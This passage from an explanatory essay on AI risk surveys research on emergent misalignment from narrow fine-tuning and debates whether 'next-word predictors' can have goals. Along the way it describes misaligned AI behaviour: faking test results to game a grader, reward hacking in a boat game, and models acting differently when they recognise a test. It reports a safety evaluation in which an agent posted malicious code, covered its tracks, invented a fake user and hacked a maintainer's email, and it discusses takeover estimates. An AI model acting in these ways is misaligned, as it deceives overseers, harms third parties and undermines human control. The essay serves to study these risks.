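To measure efficiency, the researchers scaled each addition up and down and recorded the loss on the medical examples. The general solution reached a lower loss, and typically did so with a smaller addition. To measure stability, they replaced an addition x with

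√(1 − ε²) x + εy,

where y is random noise at right angles to x, and ε sets the amount of noise. At every noise level, the loss rose more for the narrow solution. They also started from the narrow solution, removed the penalty and continued training. The model went back to the general solution and became broadly misaligned.

This is good evidence about which solution training favours, particularly the last test, in which the model moved away from a narrow solution it had already learned. But the measurements do not isolate simplicity. The general solution also fitted the medical examples better, which would favour it in training even without a simplicity bias. The losses are not quite comparable either, because the narrow solution was trained under a penalty as well as to fit the data. And a smaller addition to the weights doesn't necessarily have a shorter description, as with the networks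 that learned modular addition.

Surprisingly, a model fits medical examples better by being harmful everywhere. The narrow solution may fit worse because it sometimes fails to recognise a medical question. Suppose it gives the bad answer a probability of 60% on the 95% of medical questions it recognises, but only 0.1% on the rest. Its average loss is about 1.2 bits, whereas a model that gives bad answers a probability of 50% everywhere has a loss of 1 bit. However, language models are good at recognising medical questions, so such frequent errors seem unlikely.

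The experiments also do not show why pretraining gives models such an efficient representation of general misalignment. Soligo and colleagues found that this representation affects predictions of pretraining text more than the narrow one does. That finding would fit the persona selection model, but it would also fit other explanations.

### Challenges from 2026

Several studies from 2026 suggest that the broad solution is less general, and less inevitable, than these results imply. Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code and compared them with versions trained on secure code. Only two models, both with more than 200 billion weights, became significantly more misaligned in both training runs. One of them, DeepSeek-V3.1, was given a sentence to complete about what it would do if someone betrayed its trust. The version trained on secure code wrote about ending the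 friendship, while the version trained on insecure code wrote about threatening the person with a gun.

The broad behaviour also came late. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% of the coding task by step 8 of 40, with no significant misalignment. In five of the seven runs with emergent misalignment, stopping early avoided it while keeping at least 90% of the task performance. If the broad solution is easier to learn, we might expect it to appear first. The test could have missed a small early shift, but the results also fit a model learning the narrow task first and further training then spreading the behaviour.

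Training loss nevertheless predicts the effect fairly well. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that in most cases misalignment rose as loss on the narrow data fell. They tried several schedules for raising and lowering the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, to find a less harmful solution. None gave substantially better alignment at the same or lower loss. This supports the finding that the broad solution is hard to avoid, though they tested the schedules on only one model and one dataset of financial advice.

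The format of the examples matters as well as their content. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, rewrote bad medical advice as computer code and insecure code as advice. Such format changes reduced the misalignment rate by 52.5% on average. A preference for the general idea of harm should depend less on format than this.

They also found that "general misalignment" differed between models. Models trained on medical advice and models trained on financial advice had similar internal directions for misalignment, with a cosine similarity of 0.77 (1 means the same direction, and 0 means unrelated). The similarity between the directions in the medical-advice and insecure-code models was −0.04. Removing a medical model's own direction cut its misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%, but removing the direction taken from the insecure-code model raised them to 15.3%.

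Unnoticed differences in the data can mislead researchers too. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) at first found that 40 examples of good financial advice seemed to cure a misaligned model, which then resisted further bad training. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When the researchers made the lengths similar, the rapid cure largely disappeared, and they could misalign the model again. They did reproduce emergent misalignment, so their result only counts against claims about how easily it reverses.

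Training data do not have to be harmful to produce misaligned answers. *Position* (2026), a critique of research on misaligned models, reports misaligned answers in 5.9% of coherent responses after training on unusual aesthetic preferences, and 4.5% after training on scatological ones. An earlier study found about 4% after training on misaligned code. The rule "be harmful" is a poor description of aesthetic preferences such as liking out-of-tune recorder music. A broader rule such as "don't answer like a normal assistant" might cover both these preferences and the misaligned code, but then the general solution is not specifically about harm.

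The overall rate of misalignment may also be too coarse a measure to identify which solution a model learned. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues built a benchmark for *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) that measures eight behaviours separately, including deception, discrimination and dangerous content. They tested eight models fine-tuned on 13 data sets, leaving out test questions from the same domain as the training data. For 12 of the data sets, they also trained control models on the same prompts with good answers, and these showed almost no effect. Models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment could differ widely in which behaviours had increased. Two such models may have learned different broad solutions, but each combination of model and data set was trained only once, so some of the differences could be chance.

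### Naming the simpler solution in advance

If "simple" means a short program, a preference for simplicity predicts the wrong outcome for models trained on bad medical advice. In Python, adding the condition "if medical" to a rule for giving bad advice takes perhaps a dozen characters, or about 100 bits. Suppose the broad rule, which lacks this condition, needs one extra bit for every example of good advice on another subject. After about 100 such examples, the narrow rule, which includes the condition, gives the shorter total description. Yet the models became broadly misaligned even when five sixths of the examples gave good advice.

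The broad solution is simpler by measures taken from the network itself, such as the size of the change to its weights. But Soligo and colleagues applied these measures after training both solutions, when they already knew the result. If the model had learned the narrow solution instead, someone could have looked for a different measure on which that solution was simpler. Simplicity can't predict which solution a model will learn if the measure is chosen after the result is known.

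Researchers can fix the measure first, as Marty and colleagues did with coloured digits. For emergent misalignment, they could measure how many examples a model needs to learn a narrow behaviour and a broad one, each from data that fit only that behaviour. They could then publish a prediction before fine-tuning on data that fit both. They would have to specify the broad behaviour in advance, which is difficult because the benchmark results suggest that there may be several.

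Li and colleagues predicted part of the outcome without using simplicity. Before fine-tuning, they measured how far each test prompt was from the average training prompt in the model's internal representations. The closer a prompt was, the more harmful the model's answers to it became after fine-tuning. Across 12 combinations of model and data, the rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73. Instructing a model to act evil produced no such consistent pattern, which counts against describing the effect as a switch to an evil persona. The researchers chose the layer with the best correlation after seeing the results, but the pattern held across many layers. The method predicts which prompts fine-tuning will affect most, but not whether the model will learn a broad solution or a narrow one.

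The simplicity of goals is even harder to compare, because nobody has a list of the goals a large model could acquire or a way to measure how many bits each would take. People could call a model's goal simple after the fact, whether the model turned out to be honest or to be scheming to maximize hydrogen. The simplicity argument is a reason to investigate scheming, but developers can't yet use it to predict which training runs are likely to produce it.

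## Whether "it only predicts the next word" misleads about risk

The argument about simplicity assumes that a language model could have goals of its own. A popular argument denies this, on the grounds that such a model only predicts the next word. It goes as follows:

1. Developers trained the model to predict text.
2. Therefore, all it does is predict text.
3. A system that only predicts text has no goals.
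4. Therefore, it poses no risk from pursuing goals.

People seldom spell out all four steps. They say that a chatbot just predicts the next word, and the other steps seem to follow. In The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* (2026), Kelsey Piper quotes a writer for *The Atlantic* who said language models make "statistically informed guesses" about the next word. Piper notes that if this were the whole truth, readers could dismiss both the AI companies' promises and the warnings that AI might act against people's interests. *Transforming Agency* (Barandiaran and Almendros, 2024) describes a related argument that, apart from energy use and bias, the only problem with these systems is that people take them at face value.

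### What the deflationary authors argue

The best-known phrases that play down what language models do come from writers who were mainly arguing about something else. Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues coined "stochastic parrot" in their 2021 paper *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*. They describe a language model as stringing words together according to how words combined in its training text, without reference to meaning.

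Bender and Alexander Koller illustrated this reasoning with a thought experiment in 2020. Two people stranded on separate islands send each other messages through an undersea cable. A clever octopus taps the cable, learns which replies usually follow which messages, and starts answering in one person's place. It can keep up small talk, but it has never seen anything on land. When the other person writes that a bear is attacking and asks how to use some sticks for defence, the octopus can't help because it doesn't know what "bear" and "stick" refer to.

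According to Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, the parrot metaphor is also mainly about meaning, rather than rote copying. Philosophers still dispute whether text alone can teach a system what words refer to. But today's models give sensible advice about bears because people have written a great deal about them, so the octopus thought experiment is a poor guide to what a model can do.

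Bender, Gebru and colleagues, who called language models "stochastic parrots", warned about prejudice in the training data and about fluent text that people trust too readily. One of their examples shows that software can cause harm without having goals. Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after Facebook's translation software turned his "good morning" into "attack them".

In a 2023 *New Yorker* essay, the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang used the compression view itself to play down ChatGPT, calling it a blurry JPEG of the web. (A JPEG is an image file that saves space by discarding detail.) He starts with a German construction company's photocopier, which copied a floor plan showing three rooms of 14.13, 21.11 and 17.42 square metres but labelled all three 14.13. The copier had saved space by storing similar-looking patches only once. Chiang compares a chatbot's false statements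 to these labels because, in his view, the model fills in something plausible where compression has discarded the facts.

This is a good description of how a model stores its training text, since its weights can't hold all of it. It is less useful for judging what a model can work out. A student who has forgotten the formula for the area of a trapezium can still derive it by cutting the shape into triangles. Chiang accepted that a program could compress pages about physics better if it knew that force equals mass times acceleration. He doubted that language models had learned such rules, because GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, usually failed to add five-digit numbers. The AI-generated proofs of 2026 have made that evidence out of date. His practical concern was about people replacing search engines with chatbots and filling the web with copies of copies, not about whether a model could pursue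 goals.

In *Large Models of What?*, Birhane and McGann (2024) argue that a language model is not a linguistic agent in the way that people are, because it has no body and nothing at stake. They object to the assumptions that a language is a complete and stable thing that a model could capture, and that a data set can contain everything essential about it. They take the enactive view, on which language is an activity of living bodies in a shared situation. For example, a job applicant who answers a question is also dealing with the interviewer's mood and the risk of not getting the job.

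They also call concerns about existential risk "spurious", but only in a footnote that gives no argument, and the dismissal doesn't follow from their view of language. They say we should no more equate a model's output with human language than expect an Airbus to teach us about hummingbird flight. But an Airbus does fly, and it can crash. Similarly, a chess program has nothing at stake, yet it selects moves based on their consequences.

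Barandiaran and Almendros share much of this view of agency but don't find it reassuring. They conclude that a language model, which they call a "library-that-talks", is not an autonomous agent because, among other things, it does not maintain itself through its own activity or set its own goals. But they warn that deflationary views leave out what these systems can do and the risks they pose to society. Their standard for agency is stricter than choosing actions for their expected consequences. A guided missile steers towards its target but fails their standard, because it doesn't maintain itself or choose the target.

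### From the training task to the finished system

Developers did train today's assistants to predict text, but that description is incomplete because post-training also rewards the assistants for their answers. Piper illustrates the difference with GPT-2, a base model. When she typed "who was the president in 1880", it continued the sentence with invented details about a politician instead of giving a name. A reader commenting on her article objected that language models are next-token predictors at every stage, because fine-tuning only shifts the distribution of predictions.

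Piper and this reader use "predict" in different senses. A tennis commentator may give a 70% chance of a serve to the left, and the player may serve to the left 70% of the time, but only the commentator is making a forecast. The reader is right about the format, since every language model outputs a probability for each possible next token. In a base model, these probabilities are forecasts of existing text. After training on rewards, they are more like the player's 70%, because training has set them to produce text that scores well. In the coin-flip test described earlier, a post-trained model's preferences made its probabilities much worse forecasts.

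Piper goes too far, though, when she attributes almost all of a model's intelligent behaviour to later training. Given enough attempts, base models can solve many of the same mathematics problems as models with later training. Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2025) also point out in *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition* that pretraining still uses the vast majority of the data and computing power. An answer to the deflationary argument therefore needs to work for base models too.

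A training task does not fully describe the system that training produces. Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for inferring from the pretraining objective that a model only predicts tokens and therefore cannot reason. Hussain and colleagues joke that, by the same logic, people are "just next-child producers", because evolution selected our ancestors for leaving descendants. They object to critics who call a model "just" something simple without identifying the capacity it lacks.

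Scott Alexander's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) also compares training to evolution. Evolution shaped the human brain for reproduction, yet a monk can use that brain to take a vow of celibacy, and someone doing arithmetic isn't thinking about reproduction. Alexander's best example is a task that really is next-token prediction, taken from Anthropic research on how Claude predicts where a line of text will break. The model has to track how many characters the line already contains and compare this with the expected length. It represents these quantities as positions along a twisted curve in a six-dimensional space, and in effect compares them by rotating the curves. "It predicts the next token" is true of this task but doesn't explain how the model does it.

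It is also unclear why a critic should stop at describing language models as "next-token predictors". *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (2024) points out that a more reductive critic could call them mere number crunchers. If that description leaves out something important, "next-token predictor" may too.

These replies show that the inference is invalid, but they don't show that language models think or have goals. Evolution also produced bacteria, so a simple objective can lead to simple systems as well as complex ones. Hussain and colleagues accept this and don't argue for machine cognition. They cite the networks described earlier that carry out gradient descent on their prompts as evidence that models already use intermediate aims, but fitting numbers is very different from wanting something.

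"Only predicts text" also doesn't imply "has no goals", at least for the products that people use. As the simulated blackmailer showed, a program can carry out the plans that a pure predictor writes. A low loss doesn't prevent the predictor from writing such plans, because people in the training text often pursue goals.

### What the description gets right

Knowing the training task can help people predict a model's mistakes. In 2023, Thomas McCoy and colleagues reasoned that a system trained to predict text would do better when the task is common and the correct answer is likely text, even if neither should matter. They tested this with a cipher that shifts every letter a fixed number of places in the alphabet, so the same rule decodes any message, sensible or not. GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a likely sequence of words, but only 13% when it was an unlikely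 one.

A calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose the model occasionally misreads a letter, so the coded letters favour the correct word, "dairy", over "daily" by 20 to 1. If "daily" is 100 times as common in that position in ordinary text, the combined odds are 5 to 1 in favour of the wrong word. Weighing the evidence this way is right for predicting ordinary text but not for decoding a message.

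McCoy and colleagues later tested o1, a 2024 OpenAI model trained with reinforcement learning to reason before answering. It did much better than earlier models, especially on rare versions of common tasks, such as forming an acronym from the second letter of each word instead of the first. But it still did better when the correct answer was likely text, so the effects of pretraining can persist after reinforcement learning. Hussain and colleagues explicitly exempt McCoy's work from their criticism, because McCoy identifies particular weaknesses without denying that models have cognitive abilities.

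Millière and Buckner describe a similar weakness. Models that solve advanced mathematics problems can still fail on variations of trick questions, such as whether a kilogram of metal is heavier than a kilogram of feathers. But such errors were only a small share of the wrong answers in the test of elementary questions described earlier. People make such mistakes too. They are more likely to accept an invalid argument if they find its conclusion believable, and language models show the same bias, so these errors aren't evidence that a system can't reason at all.

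In 2022, Murray Shanahan, a professor of cognitive robotics, advised people to remind themselves regularly of what a language model actually does, but for a different reason. He argued that if someone asks a bare model who first walked on the Moon and it responds "Neil Armstrong", it has, strictly speaking, responded to the question of which words are likely to come next. He therefore thought we should be careful about saying that it knows or believes the answer.

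The reminder that a model only predicts the next word is useful. If an assistant writes "I checked the figures twice", it may have produced that sentence because similar ones often follow calculations, without having checked anything. A careful user would look for a record of the check. But the reminder is incomplete, because assistants are also trained on graded answers. If graders gave higher marks to answers that claimed to have checked, training may have rewarded the claim as well.

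### When "compression is intelligence" misleads

The same mathematics can lead to the opposite error, which is to treat compression as intelligence and infer that a model that compresses text well must understand it, and that a model that understands people will do what they mean. Good compression or prediction does not prove that a model understands its subject, as the earlier examples of the stenographer and the transformer that predicted orbits show. A model that does understand people may still not do what they mean.

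Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, give a different argument that language models understand. They say we can observe ChatGPT answering questions and making suggestions. As Millière and Buckner describe the argument, answering a question presupposes a network of beliefs and intentions, so anyone who accepts that ChatGPT answers questions should accept that it has beliefs and intentions. A sceptic could reply that "answer" has a weaker sense, in which a telephone menu also answers callers. If Cappelen and Dever are right, language models have desires as well as understanding, which gives little reassurance about risk.

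Understanding people is also different from sharing their aims. A confidence trickster may understand a lonely pensioner better than the pensioner's family does, and use that understanding to steal the pensioner's money. Geoffrey Hinton made a similar distinction at a lecture in November 2026, saying that "being intelligent and wanting what we want" are very different things (Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*).

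Better prediction may even make a model behave worse once developers train it with rewards. Suppose a coding model can't get a program to work. If it admits this, it receives 0.4 points. If it fakes the test results, it receives 1 point, or nothing if the grader notices. A model that fakes clumsily and gets caught 70% of the time averages 0.3 points for faking, so training reinforces the honest admission. A model that can predict what the grader will overlook gets caught only 10% of the time and averages 0.9 points, so training reinforces faking, even though the grader and the scoring rule haven't changed.

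### Which risks depend on the description

The table considers what would happen if the description were strictly true, so that the model's probabilities were only ever forecasts of text.

| Risk | What it requires | Would it remain? |
|---|---|---|
| People trust false statements | Fluent text | Yes |
| Someone obtains instructions for making a poison | Accurate prediction of such instructions | Yes |
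| A program carries out a simulated criminal's plan | A prompt that suggests the character, and access to tools | Yes |
| A model learns to game its grader | Training on rewards | No, but developers do train models on rewards |
| A model schemes to gain power | A lasting goal and the ability to pursue it | No, but the model could still simulate a schemer |

Paul Christiano's recent warning is mainly about models trained on rewards. Christiano helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, and he joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation in September 2026. In a lecture in Toronto that November, he said there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. He defines a takeover, as quoted in *Driverless* (Wells, 2026), as a situation in which AI systems are "pursuing goals" and in charge, and nobody can stop them. He puts the probability at about 50% if development continues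 as fast as possible.

Christiano's reasoning starts from reinforcement learning rather than prediction. This matters because the definition refers to goals, and a critic who thinks models only predict the next word might object to that. 凤凰网's *OpenAI新董事严厉警告* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes a statement in which he said that reinforcement learning trains models to get as much reward as possible. In theory, he wrote, this could lead them to pursue goals that are related to reward but conflict with people's aims, and so to seek power, undermine human control and hide what they have done. Field similarly reports that, according to the lecture, training rewards a model for scoring high rather than for helping people, and models are learning to game the grading.

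A program doesn't have to be a language model to game a score. In 2016, OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* described a program that learned to play a boat-racing game. The game gave points for hitting targets along the course, not for finishing. The program found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. It kept crashing and catching fire and never finished the race, but it scored higher than human players. Asking whether the program was "only" a predictor would not have helped explain this behaviour.

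In the lecture, Christiano also described a safety evaluation of a Claude agent by the UK AI Security Institute. Field reports that the agent posted malicious code on the code-sharing site GitHub to complete its assigned challenge. When people got in the way, it covered its tracks, created a second agent that posed as a user of the software to make the request seem reasonable, and hacked the code maintainer's email.

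If this account is accurate, the agent chose its actions for their effects on other people, which is goal-directed behaviour in the sense used here. Millière and Buckner consider such systems' agency very limited and compare them to passive tools, but inventing a false ally to win an argument doesn't fit that comparison well. However, the agent was working on a challenge that its evaluators had set, and the incident doesn't show that it sought power for its own sake, or what caused the behaviour. Training on rewards may have caused it, or the model may have been continuing in the character of a hacker. To distinguish these explanations, researchers could give the same challenge to versions of the model saved before and after reinforcement learning.

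Christiano's probabilities are personal judgments. He puts the risk of a takeover in the next year closer to 10% than to 1% (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). This estimate depends largely on how fast AI improves, how well companies protect their models from theft, and whether anyone would slow down in time. Critics could reasonably dispute his views on any of these. The objection that pretraining minimizes cross-entropy loss is much less relevant.

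Testing models for dangerous goals is also difficult. In a later lecture, Christiano said that models can recognise when they are being tested and already adjust their behaviour to what the evaluator seems to be looking for (Gibbs (2026), in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*). Even a pure text predictor might do this, because it has to infer what kind of document it is continuing, and a safety test is often recognisable as a test. If guards are watching a prisoner in a story, a good predictor will write a well-behaved prisoner, which reveals very little about how the prisoner will behave once the guards leave.
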